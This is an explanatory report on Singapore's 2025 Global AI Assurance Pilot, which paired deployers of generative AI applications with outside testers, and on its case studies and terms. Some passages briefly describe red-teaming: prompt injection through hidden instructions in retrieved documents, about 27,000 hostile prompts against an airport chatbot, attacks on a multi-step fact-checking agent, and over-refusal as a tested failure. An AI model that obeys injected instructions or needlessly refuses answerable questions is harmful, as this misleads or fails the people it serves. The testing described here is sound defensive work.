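# Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot: its launch in February 2025 and its design

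## What did Singapore announce in Paris in February 2025, and why?

The Global AI Assurance Pilot was a programme in which organisations had outside firms test their generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content). Singapore launched the pilot in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, an international meeting of political, business and civil society leaders, and published the results that May. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government body responsible for Singapore's digital economy and media, ran the pilot with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation.

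AI assurance means assessing whether people can trust an AI system for its purpose, and communicating the result to those who rely on it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) defines it similarly, as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". A company that tests its own chatbot but doesn't share the results is therefore not providing assurance. The pilot dealt with technical testing, which means running a system on chosen inputs and measuring its outputs. Checking an organisation's policies and procedures is a separate activity.

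A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model (LLM), on which developers build many applications. An application is the complete product or tool that people use, including the model and its instructions, data sources, filters and links to other systems. For example, a hospital's tool for summarising patient records is an application, and the LLM in it may also be used in a bank's helpdesk. A deployer is an organisation that puts a generative AI application into use. In the pilot, deployers submitted their applications for testing. A tester is an outside firm that provides software or services for testing AI applications.

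### From self-testing to outside testers

The pilot followed almost three years of Singaporean work on AI testing, which began with companies testing their own systems. In May 2022 Josephine Teo, then Minister for Communications and Information, launched AI Verify at the World Economic Forum in Davos. A company could use this software toolkit and testing framework to produce a report on its AI system for managers and business partners. Ten companies, including Google, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines, had already tried it or commented on it. The Ministry of Communications and Information's launch release, *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), warned that a tested system could still be biased or unsafe.

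AI Verify's framework had eleven principles, including transparency and human oversight, but its software ran technical tests on only three of them: fairness, explainability and robustness. Companies recorded process checks for the other eight. The tests worked only on models that sort cases into categories or predict a number from tables or images, so they could not be used on LLMs.

Those details come from a June 2023 release, posted on Microsoft's site, announcing the AI Verify Foundation (Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023)). IMDA set up the foundation to turn AI Verify into an open-source project and extend it to generative AI with outside help. Seven "premier members" were to set its direction: IMDA itself, Aicadium (an AI company owned by the state investor Temasek), Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. From the start, then, these members included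 companies that sell the kind of system the foundation helps to test.

In the same release, the government said it did not then intend to pass a general AI law, and argued that testing tools and standards had to be ready before regulation could work. This policy helps explain the pilot, since Singapore planned to build up testing without first making it compulsory. An accompanying discussion paper by IMDA and Aicadium listed third-party assurance among six areas that needed attention.

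Later in 2023, IMDA and the foundation tried a three-party arrangement in the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox. Each case was to involve a model developer, an application deployer and a third-party tester where possible, according to *IMDA and AI Verify Foundation announce first of its kind Generative AI*, a notice from the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. The 2025 pilot's pairings included only the deployer and the tester.

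On 31 May 2024, Teo launched Project Moonshot, the foundation's open-source toolkit for testing generative AI. According to IMDA's *Singapore Launches Project Moonshot* (2024), it combines benchmarking (asking a system a fixed set of questions and scoring the answers) with red teaming (deliberately trying to make the system misbehave), and it can test either a model or an application. This closed the gap in AI Verify's software, though a company could still use Moonshot on its own.

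The AI Verify Foundation made the case for outside testers in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), a policy document that includes "Testing and Assurance" among its nine areas. The framework draws on finance and healthcare, where independent verification is routine, and considers both how to test and who should do it. In the near term, the foundation expected outside testers to use the same benchmarks as developers. Later, common methods would make results comparable, and bodies such as ISO/IEC and IEEE could turn those methods into formal standards for mature areas. The foundation also wanted a pool of qualified testers independent of the companies they tested, and "eventually" an accreditation mechanism to confirm their independence and competence.

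According to the framework, benchmarking and red teaming "still fall far short" of a robust assessment of a model's performance and safety. This weakens the case for selling such tests to third parties, but it is also a reason to run a pilot before writing a standard.

### The announcement

By February 2025 Teo was Minister for Digital Development and Information. She announced the pilot on Monday 10 February, during a panel at the summit, and her ministry (MDDI) and IMDA issued a joint press release dated the next day. Their two copies of the release give different titles for the panel. IMDA's *Singapore announces new AI Safety initiatives at the global AI Action Summit* (2025) calls it "Monitoring AI Risks at the Frontier", while MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025) calls it "Fuelling Trustworthy AI Innovation Through Collaboration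 Between Industry & Government". MDDI's version is almost certainly right, because the transcript in which Teo introduces the pilot, MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo Panel Discussion at AI Action Summit* (2025), bears the same title. The difference matters only because IMDA's title suggests a concern with the most advanced models, and the pilot did not test foundation models.

The launch was also on the programme of a side event that the AI Verify Foundation held with MLCommons, according to the foundation's *AI Assurance & Testing*. MLCommons produces AI benchmarks and had agreed in 2024 to work with the foundation on a common set of safety tests.

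Singapore announced two other initiatives alongside the pilot. With Japan, it released a joint report, through the international network of government AI safety institutes, on whether LLM safeguards remain effective across ten languages. IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence also published the results of a red-teaming exercise from late 2024, in which participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries (over 350 people according to IMDA's copy of the release, over 50 according to the ministry's) tested four LLMs for cultural bias. Both initiatives examined models, while the pilot examined the products that companies build with them.

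### Teo's case for the pilot

On the panel, Teo began by saying that companies have a better idea than officials of which uses of AI the market will accept, so the government wanted to learn from them. She then argued that AI applications need testing because their risks become more prominent as more of them reach the market. Her example was a bank that uses AI to approve credit. Customers cannot inspect the system to see whether it has a built-in bias against people like them, so someone has to test it properly for fairness.

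The example makes the need for assurance clear, but it does not obviously fit this pilot, which was for applications containing an LLM or a similar model. Credit approval is a classic use of older models that sort applicants into categories, and AI Verify could already test such models for fairness. A bank might well use an LLM in the process, for instance to read an applicant's documents, but Teo did not say so.

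She then went through the sequence from AI Verify to Project Moonshot and introduced the pilot as the new step. Testing providers existed, but "they need to be able to find where the demand is", and the pilot would match them with it. Her claim was that firms able to test and companies with something worth testing did not meet often enough, which is a problem with the market more than with the technology. This fits the policy of 2023. A law that requires audits gives auditors customers, but Singapore had no general law of that kind for AI, so testers had to rely on companies that saw some advantage in paying.

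For Teo, that advantage was trust. In remarks quoted in GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*, she called it the foundation of widespread adoption. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the AI Verify Foundation's report on the results, similarly lists three beliefs behind the pilot, the first being that generative AI can do great good if organisations adopt it at scale. So although the government presented the pilot as an AI safety initiative, the reasons it gave were largely about getting companies to use AI, with safety as a condition of that.

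Weak demand may not have been the main obstacle. When the UK government studied its own assurance market, it too found that third-party firms made up a relatively small part of it. But the barriers it listed in September 2025 mostly limited supply: a shortage of skilled staff, clients unwilling to share information about their systems, too little joint research, and no reliable way for buyers to judge the quality of a tester's work. The last of these also reduces demand, since few companies will pay for a test they cannot evaluate. The UK findings may not apply to Singapore, but if they do, introducing testers to deployers would solve only part of the problem.

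Teo's remarks also help explain why Singapore called the scheme "Global" and launched it in Paris. Later in the discussion she said that countries cannot always harmonise their standards but should at least make them interoperable, because companies draw their teams and data from several jurisdictions. A local standard would be of limited use to a small country whose testing firms want foreign clients.

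### The three target outcomes

The organisers wanted the pilot to contribute to testing standards, lay foundations for a viable assurance market and inform the makers of testing tools. They worded these aims differently across documents. The table compares the AI Verify Foundation's one-page primer, *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), with the press release and the May 2025 report.

| Aim | Primer, February | Press release, February | Report, May |
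|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Feed into future standards | Shape future assurance standards and services | Provide inputs into future standards for technical testing |
| Market | Support growth of the assurance market | Grow local and international third-party markets | Raise awareness of how external assurance can build trust; lay a foundation for potential accreditation programmes |
| Tools | Help toolmakers shape their product plans | No equivalent; instead, practical input to AI governance frameworks | Provide inputs to plans for open-source and commercial tools, including Moonshot |

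The aim in the press release is the most ambitious of the three: the pilot is a testbed to "establish global best practices". The aim in the primer is to codify norms that were already emerging. By May the organisers were no longer promising market growth, only greater awareness and a foundation for something later. That goal is more realistic for a project of a few months, and it is also easier to claim as met.

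The substantive addition in the May report is accreditation, which means formally recognising that a testing firm is competent, not certifying that an AI application is safe. The report lists it among the outcomes with which the pilot "was launched", but neither the primer nor the press release mentions it. Two law firms' summaries of the February documents, Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at Global AI Action Summit* and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2025), cover the three aims but don't mention accreditation. The AI Verify Foundation's own summary page for the pilot, *Global AI Assurance Pilot*, also lists the outcomes without it.

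The organisers had thought of accreditation before they saw the results, since the 2024 framework had already proposed it as something for "eventually". They probably had it in mind as a distant goal in February, did not advertise it, and by May felt able to connect it to the pilot. The foundation later started an accreditation programme for testers.

### Early reactions

The first published comments were favourable and came mostly from people close to the subject or to the pilot itself. Lianhe Zaobao (2025), Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, spoke to Simon Chesterman, a professor at the National University of Singapore who works on AI governance and also held a senior post in a national AI body. He compared an LLM to "a very smart intern with a drinking problem" because its work can be excellent but somebody has to check it. He thought Singapore's three initiatives all increased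 checking, and therefore trust. He also praised the country for widening a debate that tends to focus on the European Union, the United States and China. His comparison is a good argument for testing in general, but it does not address whether pairing companies with commercial testers is the best way to do it.

The newspaper also quoted April Chin, who ran the Singapore business of Resaro, a testing company with offices there and in Germany. She said the pilot would let Resaro reach a wider market and meet a growing demand for assurance, and that its tests would give organisations the technical evidence they needed to adopt AI with confidence. Resaro was about to take part as a tester and stood to gain customers, so her welcome shows little more than that the offer appealed to the firms it was designed for. Her confidence about growing demand is also slightly at odds with Teo's account, in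 which testers needed help to find that demand.

Charmian Aw, a lawyer and partner at Hogan Lovells, gave a more detached account in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2025). She listed the risks that testing might cover, including unfair treatment, data leaks, financial loss and a lack of human oversight. She also noted that the pilot would not test the underlying foundation models, a limit the other commentators did not mention.

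## Why test the application and not only the model inside it?

The organisers focused on applications because they thought that most testing effort was already going into foundation models, and too little into the products that companies build with them. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the full account of the pilot, explains their reasoning. They believed in the benefits of large-scale AI adoption, but thought it required applications much more reliable than the general-purpose models inside them. The report describes existing work on the safety and capability of models as "necessary, but not sufficient" to reach that level of reliability.

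### Context and complexity

The foundation says applications must meet a higher bar for two reasons, which it calls context and complexity. Context means that an application does a particular job for a particular organisation, and the job determines how much error people can tolerate. A hospital can accept very few hallucinations (facts that the model has made up), while an internal staff helpdesk can tolerate more. The same model may be inside both, so a test of the model can't show whether either product is good enough. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines that draws on the pilot, takes the same view and leaves each organisation to set its own pass mark.

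Context also affects what counts as an error. Fourtitude, which makes a customer service chatbot for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, was worried that its answers might offend Malaysian religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. Standard Chartered, a bank whose tool drafts emails to wealth management clients, was worried about breaking the rules on investment advice. A general test for harmful language would only partly cover the first risk and would miss the second.

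An application is complex because companies connect the model to their existing data, processes and systems. Each connection can introduce errors, but the added parts can also catch them. In Fourtitude's chatbot, for example, a filter checks each message against the client's policies before the model receives it, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025). An application can therefore be safer or less reliable than its model, and in either case the model's own score is a poor guide to how the application will perform.

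The organisers sometimes overstated the contrast between general chatbots and specific applications. By the foundation's own argument about context, the stakes depend on what people use a product for. Yet *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses* (Damazo-Santos, 2025) quotes Shameek Kundu, the foundation's executive director, as saying that the stakes are "much higher" when organisations move from chatbots and personal productivity tools to "real-life use cases". That is plausible for a hospital, but one of the pilot's applications was an airport's virtual concierge, and people also ask general chatbots about their health and money.

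### How an application that retrieves documents can fail

Thirteen of the pilot's 17 applications used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and an LLM answers from them. The AI Verify Foundation's *HTX x Knovel* (2025) describes basic RAG in three steps: preparing the documents, retrieving the relevant parts and generating an answer. Many applications also have filters before and after the model. Suppose an employee asks a company helpdesk how much parental leave they can take.

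1. Before anyone asks a question, the application splits the company's documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the staff handbook is out of date, or the software garbles a table of leave entitlements, every later step works from bad material.
2. An input filter screens the question. It may block a perfectly good question because it mentions pregnancy, or let through a message that someone wrote to override the application's instructions.
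3. The application searches for the passages closest in meaning to the question. It may return the rules for a different country, or return the right passage along with so many irrelevant ones that the model picks the wrong one.
4. The model receives the question, the passages and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and writes an answer. It may misread the right passage, or ignore it and answer from its general training. It may also follow a malicious instruction that somebody has hidden in a document.
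5. An output filter screens the answer. It may delete a correct answer, or fail to remove another employee's personal details.

A test of the model alone covers only part of the fourth step. Testers can give the model passages and check how well it answers from them. But they choose those passages themselves, so they never come across the company's old handbook, its faulty search or its overcautious filter.

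Testers need to check the application's search as well as its answers. They often measure an answer's "faithfulness", the share of its claims that the retrieved passages support. But if the helpdesk finds the wrong country's leave rules and reports them accurately, its answer is completely faithful and still wrong. QuantPi, a German testing firm, tested the search in an investment research assistant that a company called Unique provides to banks. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Unique x QuantPi* (2025), QuantPi had the search return ten passages for each query. One of its measures was how high the first relevant passage ranked, with a score of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, averaged over all queries.

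An application can make more errors than the model inside it because its other steps can also fail. In a hypothetical application, retrieval finds the right document 95 times in 100, and the model answers correctly from the right document 98 times in 100. If a correct answer needs both, the application is right 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931 of the time, or about 93 times in 100. Testers who always gave the model the right document would expect two errors in 100 answers, but users would get about seven.

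By the same calculation, a perfect model would raise the application's score only to 95, while perfect retrieval would raise it to 98. A company that looked only at the model's score might pay for a better model, though even a perfect one would remove little more than a quarter of the application's errors.

### The medical report summariser at Changi General Hospital

One of the pilot's case studies describes the testing of an application built by Changi General Hospital (CGH), a major public hospital in Singapore. The application summarises colonoscopy reports and the laboratory reports on tissue samples. It also follows a US expert group's guidelines to recommend when the patient should return for another examination. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), the application ran on PAIR, a Singapore government platform, and used a version of the Claude model with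 extra training. The reports went straight to the model with a prompt, without a retrieval step.

CGH hoped to use the application widely without a person checking every summary. It already had an open-source tool that scored the summaries automatically, but it didn't know whether doctors would agree with the scores. The AI Verify Foundation points out that a standard score can give every claim in a report equal weight, even though a wrong number of polyps can invalidate the whole summary.

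SoftServe, a digital consulting company, kept the existing score for comparison and added separate checks on eight key facts and on the final recommendation. The hospital's experts supplied the correct answers for about 100 anonymised past reports. The hospital also changed its prompt slightly so that the application gave the eight facts in a fixed format, and SoftServe wrote the medical guidelines as explicit rules in Python code. SoftServe then designed five tests.

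| Test | What SoftServe compared |
|---|---|
| A | The facts the application extracted, with the experts' facts |
| B | The application's recommendation, with the experts' recommendation |
| C | The extracted facts with one another (for example, a report with no adenomas, a type of polyp, should have no "largest adenoma") |
| D | The application's recommendation, with the rules in the guidelines |
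| E | The experts' answers with one another (not run during the pilot) |

These comparisons followed fixed rules, so SoftServe didn't need a second LLM to judge the results. The work took the two teams about 30 hours, and running the model cost very little.

CGH and SoftServe kept the scores confidential, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the application was. But they disclosed that it sometimes made the right recommendation after getting the facts wrong. This can happen when several criteria lead to the same recommendation. For instance, if one polyp is large enough to warrant an early return visit, the application can miscount the polyps and still recommend the right date. A doctor who checked only the recommendation would miss the error, and the same mistake could lead to a wrong recommendation for another patient. In the Starter Kit, IMDA gives this as a general reason to test an application's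 components even when its outputs look correct.

The testers also found that extracting the facts one at a time seemed significantly more accurate than extracting them all at once, which gave the hospital a specific change to try. Some of the problems came from the test itself, because SoftServe's Python rules left out a few unusual cases.

The test was small. Even if the application had made no errors on 100 reports, its true error rate could plausibly have been as high as 3 in 100 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The testers thought 100 documents could not capture the variety of real reports, and suggested that measuring real-world accuracy would take about 1,000. Because they didn't run test E, they may have missed contradictions in the experts' answers. The prompt had also been changed, so the version they tested was not quite the original application.

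The case supports the argument about context better than the one about complexity. CGH's application was mostly a model and a prompt, and the factual errors came from the model. Still, a general test of Claude would probably have missed them, because it would not have used the hospital's prompt or its reports, with their abbreviations and jargon. The testers also concluded that an expert had to stay involved to deal with unusual cases, which complicated CGH's plan to do without manual checks.

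### What an application test can't show

The results of an application test can go out of date quickly. IMDA calls tests before launch "only a snapshot" and advises developers to repeat them after significant changes, including a change of model. Many deployers depend on a supplier that regularly releases new models, and their own engineers keep changing the other parts. The AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Management Institution x LatticeFlow AI* (2025), on another retrieval application, describes constant changes to the search ranking, the document-reading software and the data sources. The testers concluded that tests should be automated and easy to repeat. Unique and QuantPi wanted to know how replacing the LLM would affect their results, but left that question for after the pilot.

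Rare failures are difficult to find with the few hundred prompts that most testers in the pilot used. Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, wrote in the main report that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. IMDA repeated the figure in the Starter Kit, but it is far too low. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing such a failure is only about 63% (1 − 0.9999^10,000). Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts.

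Testers also need access to the application, which deployers may have good reasons to limit. In the wealth management case, LatticeFlow could not access the deployer's prompts and documents for privacy reasons. It supplied its own data and focused on the core model, although the pilot was meant to test more than the model. Its bias tests, for example, used public benchmarks that did not directly reflect the application's purpose. When testers use a mock-up instead of the live system, the results depend on how closely the two match. The AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025), about a chatbot at the Singaporean bank UOB, notes that testing in a highly regulated environment requires a very realistic mock-up.

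Even a thorough application test reveals little about other uses of the same model. A good result for CGH's summariser would not help a bank decide whether to use the same model in its helpdesk. Model testing has an advantage here, because a flaw in the model is relevant to everyone who builds on it.

Model testing is also the better way to look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. A hospital has little reason to pay for such a test, and its application's instructions and filters might hide the ability. People who wanted to misuse the model would not use the hospital's application to do it. The Starter Kit's five risks for applications are hallucination, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The kit mentions "extreme risks" only where IMDA refers readers to a separate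 catalogue of model tests.

The organisers accepted that model testing was necessary, and Singapore released two pieces of model-testing work on the same day as the pilot. One was the red-teaming exercise on cultural bias, which covered four models, including Claude, according to MDDI. Fourtitude's Malaysian chatbot also uses Claude, so the findings could help its developers decide what to test, but would be of little use to CGH.

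However, the main report also calls for a "shift" from the safety of foundation models to the reliability of whole applications. This combines two separate changes, in what people test and what they test it for. Testers can examine an application for safety, as the firm PRISM Eval did when it tried to get harmful content out of Changi Airport's chatbot, or a model for reliability. The organisers' argument is a good reason to add application tests, but not to test models less.

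## How were companies matched with testers, and on what terms?

Companies that wanted to join the pilot sent the AI Verify Foundation an expression of interest in February 2025. Under the timetable in its one-page primer, the foundation would confirm the participants that month, and they would carry out the tests in March and April. In May the organisers would compile the lessons and present them at Asia Tech x Singapore, a technology conference.

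The pilot kept fairly closely to this schedule. According to a later summary by the AI Verify Foundation, deployers and testers worked together from March to May, so some pairs may have needed longer than planned. The foundation and IMDA released the results at the conference on 29 May 2025 and also held a discussion there for people who test AI at work, according to the foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. Resaro already had a place in the pilot by the day after the launch, Lianhe Zaobao reported.

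### Changi Airport's route through the pilot

Changi Airport Group entered AskMax, a chatbot that answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. Its testers were PRISM Eval from Paris and Guardrails AI from San Francisco. The AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes what each did.

The first step was to choose what to test. PRISM Eval's software could test for 17 categories of harmful behaviour, and the pair chose six, including hate, illegal activities and social engineering (manipulating people into, for example, giving away a password). Guardrails AI took on hallucination, toxic language and over-refusal, where a chatbot declines a question it has the information to answer.

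Both testers worked on copies of the chatbot, which took a lot of effort to set up. The chatbot's developer spent about a week building and documenting a link between PRISM Eval's copy and its software. PRISM Eval upgraded that software in the middle of the pilot, which broke the existing scripts, and the team had to adjust them before it could finish. The airport's staff spent about 50 hours on preparation, coordination and writing up, and PRISM Eval spent about 50 more.

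PRISM Eval sent the chatbot about 27,000 hostile prompts. An LLM scored each reply from -2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and PRISM Eval counted a score of 3 or more as a successful attack. Guardrails AI simulated about 100 conversations on each topic and scored them with three automated judges, and its staff checked a sample by hand. It had adjusted the judges over three or four rounds to match the criteria it had discussed with the airport. The testing priorities changed partway through because the same problems kept coming up in the early conversations.

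The published case study includes the methods, the hours and the difficulties, but not how often AskMax failed. The industry has no accepted threshold for how well a public chatbot should resist attack, so the airport had to judge the results against its own expectations.

The AI Verify Foundation says pairs usually needed 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, though a few needed hundreds of hours. Participants spent much of the available time deciding what to test and how, so they had little left for running the tests and kept most of them small.

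The deployer's share of the work could be quite small. *AI Verify Foundation*, Unique's own account of its test with QuantPi, reports that Unique spent about 16 hours, 12 on engineering and 4 on expert review. QuantPi spent about 60 hours.

### How the pairs formed

Some deployers and testers joined the pilot already paired, and the AI Verify Foundation introduced others to each other. In its main report, the foundation does not identify which pairs it introduced or give the number of each kind. The number of introduced pairs would be useful because Teo had presented the pilot as a way to help testers find customers, and only those pairs are evidence that testers needed the help.

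One pair probably did not need to be introduced to each other. Knovel Engineering, a Singapore technology consultancy, tested a staff assistant for HTX, the government agency that develops technology for public safety. The AI Verify Foundation describes Knovel as an "industry partner" of HTX, which suggests the two had worked together before.

The foundation also did not publish its criteria for matching the others. It may have considered the type of application, the risks, the location or just who was available. With 17 deployers, it may not have needed a formal procedure.

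The AI Verify Foundation later wrote that deployers got an evaluation by specialists, while testers got experience with real applications and a chance to refine their methods on them. Testers also got a published case study to show future clients, and the deployer itself might become a client.

The pairing of CheckMate and Advai shows why a tester might want to take part even if the deployer had little money. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025), CheckMate is a volunteer-run service that uses an LLM agent to check suspicious messages people send it over WhatsApp. The agent can search the internet, open web pages and scan links. Advai is a British testing company that has worked with the UK's Ministry of Defence and National Cyber Security Centre. A volunteer group is an unlikely customer for such a firm, but CheckMate's agent was good to practise on because it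 worked in several steps. Advai could see how the agent passed work from one step to the next, and used this to improve its attacks.

### The five ground rules

The main report refers to "three ground rules" but lists five. The foundation did not give a separate reason for each rule, though their purposes are fairly clear from what it wanted to learn.

1. **The application had to use at least one LLM or multi-modal model** (a model that also handles images, audio or video). This kept the pilot to generative AI and excluded older kinds of model, such as conventional credit-scoring systems.
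2. **The application had to be live, or the company had to intend to launch it.** The organisers did not accept proofs of concept (trial versions that only show an idea can work). A company that is about to put a product in front of users has to decide which errors it can tolerate, and the organisers wanted to see how companies made that decision.
3. **The work had to be technical testing.** The pilot was supposed to contribute to standards for technical tests, and process checks would not have helped with that.
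4. **Testers had to examine the application, and not just the foundation model.** The word "just" left room to test the model as well, as LatticeFlow did.
5. **The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.** This prevented companies from marking their own work, and it gave the testing firms the outside role that they hoped to sell.

The last rule required the tester to be a separate organisation from the deployer but did not forbid other business between them. Knovel could therefore test an application for HTX despite their existing partnership, and a tester could hope to win more work from the deployer whose product it tested.

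### Who took part

The organisers counted 17 deployers and 16 testers, for a total of 33 participating organisations. About half were from Singapore, and the others came from Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Switzerland, Taiwan, the UK and the US. The deployers worked in ten industries, including banking, healthcare and software. The table combines the main report's list of pairs with the descriptions in the AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium*.

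| Deployer | Application | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Changi Airport Group | Chatbot for travellers | PRISM Eval; Guardrails AI |
| Changi General Hospital | Medical report summariser | SoftServe |
| CheckMate | Scam and fact-checking service | Advai |
| Fourtitude | Customer service chatbot | AIDX |
| HTX | Staff assistant | Knovel |
| MIND Interview | Screening of job candidates | Fairly AI |
| MSD | Writing of clinical study reports | Resaro |
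| NCS | Assistant for rewriting code | Parasoft |
| Standard Chartered | Drafting of emails to wealth management clients | PwC |
| Synapxe | Health information assistant | AIDX |
| Tookitaki | Anti-money-laundering assistant | Resaro |
| ultra mAInds | Company document search | AIDX; Aiquris |
| Unique | Investment research assistant | QuantPi |
| UOB | Internal question-and-answer chatbot | PwC |
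| Unnamed wealth management institution | Investment insights for relationship managers | LatticeFlow |
| Unnamed multinational insurer | Public road safety chatbot | Verify AI |
| Unnamed high-tech manufacturer | Multilingual internal knowledge bot | Vulcan |

The table lists only 15 testers. The sixteenth, Ragas, gave participants support and expert advice but had no deployer of its own. IMDA's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025) is therefore slightly wrong to say that 16 testers "were paired with 17 deployers". Three firms worked on seven of the 17 applications: AIDX on three, and PwC and Resaro on two each.

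"Deployer" was also a loose term in the pilot. Fourtitude, MIND Interview, Tookitaki, Unique and ultra mAInds had built their applications for business clients to deploy. A good result for one of these products may not hold for every client, since each will connect it to different documents and have different rules.

The foundation counted 16 of the 17 applications as live, a term that covered anything from a limited trial to a service for the general public. Seven of the 16 were in beta (a trial release) or open only to selected users, so the other nine were in full production. The remaining application was still in testing. The second ground rule allowed applications at all of these stages.

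Of the 17 applications, 12 were for staff of the deployers or their clients, mostly specialists such as software engineers, and five were for customers or citizens. In 12 of the 17, a person was part of the workflow, for instance to check an output before anyone used it. The AI Verify Foundation says people were also heavily involved in the other five, but outside the immediate workflow. The pilot therefore included few products that worked without close supervision.

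Three deployers stayed anonymous, including the insurer, even though anybody could use its chatbot without logging in. MSD, a pharmaceutical company, allowed the foundation to name it, but the main report lists its application only as "Confidential". According to the compendium, the application helps to write clinical study reports. Participants evidently had some say over what the organisers published about them, but the foundation did not say how much.

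### Costs and confidentiality

The main report contains little about money. Participants were inconsistent in reporting the costs of computing and running the models, and the foundation concluded only that these costs did not appear significant in such a short pilot. The main expense was probably people's time. The foundation did not state whether testers charged or how much.

The best evidence on fees comes from the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which IMDA and the foundation launched in July 2025 as a continuing version of the pilot. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) warns deployers that testers may want to earn money from the sandbox, especially if they have already done a free test there or in the pilot. This implies that at least some of the pilot's tests were free to the deployer, but it does not show how many were or whether any deployers paid.

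Free testing would make sense for both sides in a pilot. The deployer takes little financial risk on a service it has never bought before, and the tester gets experience and publicity. But QuantPi's 60 hours, for example, are about a week and a half of one person's work, and a small company could not give that much away for long.

IMDA and the foundation wanted to know how the deployer viewed the risks, how the tester designed and ran the tests, and what the two had learned, but they did not ask to see the test results. Unique and QuantPi signed a non-disclosure agreement. Other pairs may have done the same, though the main report does not mention a standard contract.

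Deployers could also limit what the tester saw. Confidentiality, privacy or security restrictions caused difficulties in five of the 17 cases, because testers could not access data, system prompts or sometimes the application itself. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025), the team testing the insurer's chatbot had access only to its final answers, roughly what a website visitor would see. The team, Verify AI, was still one of only two testers to use tens of thousands of test cases or more.

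The testers' software was another obstacle. Ten testers ran the tests on their own platforms, which were difficult to install inside a deployer's network in the time available. They did not need to install them if the deployer opened a connection to the application or sent suitably anonymised data. At least two deployers instead gave the tester access to a staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing.

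Every application got a published case study, but the foundation took participants' worries about disclosure into account when it wrote up the pilot. Some testers did not want to reveal too much about their methods, especially their attacks, which competitors could copy. There was similar concern about publishing the applications' internal design. The case studies are therefore most informative about the choice of risks, the type of test and the practical problems.

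### What the sandbox's terms add

The sandbox's rules are much more explicit than the pilot's. The organisers had several months of experience when they wrote the sandbox's rules, so those rules are not evidence of what the pilot's participants agreed to. The table compares the rules with what the organisers disclosed about the pilot.

| Term | Pilot, February to May 2025 | Sandbox, as of July 2025 |
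|---|---|---|
| Finding a partner | Some pairs formed themselves; the foundation introduced others | The foundation tries to match interested firms |
| Who runs the tests | An outside tester | The tester, never IMDA or the foundation |
| Access to results | The organisers did not seek it | Deployer and tester only, unless one of them asks to share the results |
| Publication | A case study for each application | Limited details in a set format, without test results |
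| Testers' fees | Not stated, but some tests were apparently free | Testers may charge; IMDA and the foundation do not charge for guidance or introductions |
| Public funding | Not stated | Partial funding for deployers under discussion |
| Regulators | Not stated | May take part or observe, but participants can decline |
| Regulatory approval | Not mentioned | None |

The funding would help deployers pay their testers, and one criterion would be whether the testing took place in Singapore. The sandbox also required each application to add something new to what the organisers knew, such as an industry or type of risk that the pilot had not covered. This requirement does not appear among the pilot's ground rules. Its testers had to show technical expertise and understand the difference between testing a model and testing an application. For the pilot, the foundation called the testers "specialist"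 and "leading" firms but did not explain how it had checked their expertise.

By late 2026 the sandbox had become more openly commercial. The AI Verify Foundation introduces deployers and testers to each other according to their objectives and preferences, and deployers then choose a partner "based on commercial discussions".

The organisers' main accounts of the pilot leave out several of its terms. The launch press release from MDDI and IMDA gave no terms on cost or confidentiality and referred readers to an annex for details. Rajah & Tann Asia and Baker McKenzie published summaries of the launch documents that describe the pairing and its goals but not these terms. Neither the primer nor the main report covers how many organisations applied, whether the foundation turned any away, whether it paid any of the costs, or whether a participant could withdraw its case study.

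The pilot does not appear to have certified applications. None of these documents offers a certificate or sets a pass mark, and the organisers could hardly have certified an application without seeing its results. A deployer could tell its customers that an outside firm had tested its product and point them to a public description of the method. The deployer and its tester could decide whether to show customers the scores.

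## Did the design serve the pilot's three aims?

The pilot did more for testing standards than for its other two aims. It gave IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation a lot of practical experience to write guidance from, but there is less evidence that it created demand for testers or improved their tools. Several later programmes grew partly out of it, though Singapore might have started some of them anyway.

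### What the organisers learned about testing

Deciding what to test was one of the harder parts of the pilot. Deployers worried most about inaccurate or incomplete answers, followed by unsafe content and breaches of their industry's rules. PwC and Standard Chartered started from a broad catalogue of AI risks and rated how much each mattered to the bank's email tool. AIDX and Fourtitude started from what mattered to the company and the people its chatbot would affect. According to the AI Verify Foundation, starting from a catalogue is more reassuring when a company has to satisfy a regulator. The second approach is often faster, but the company may have to justify its choices later.

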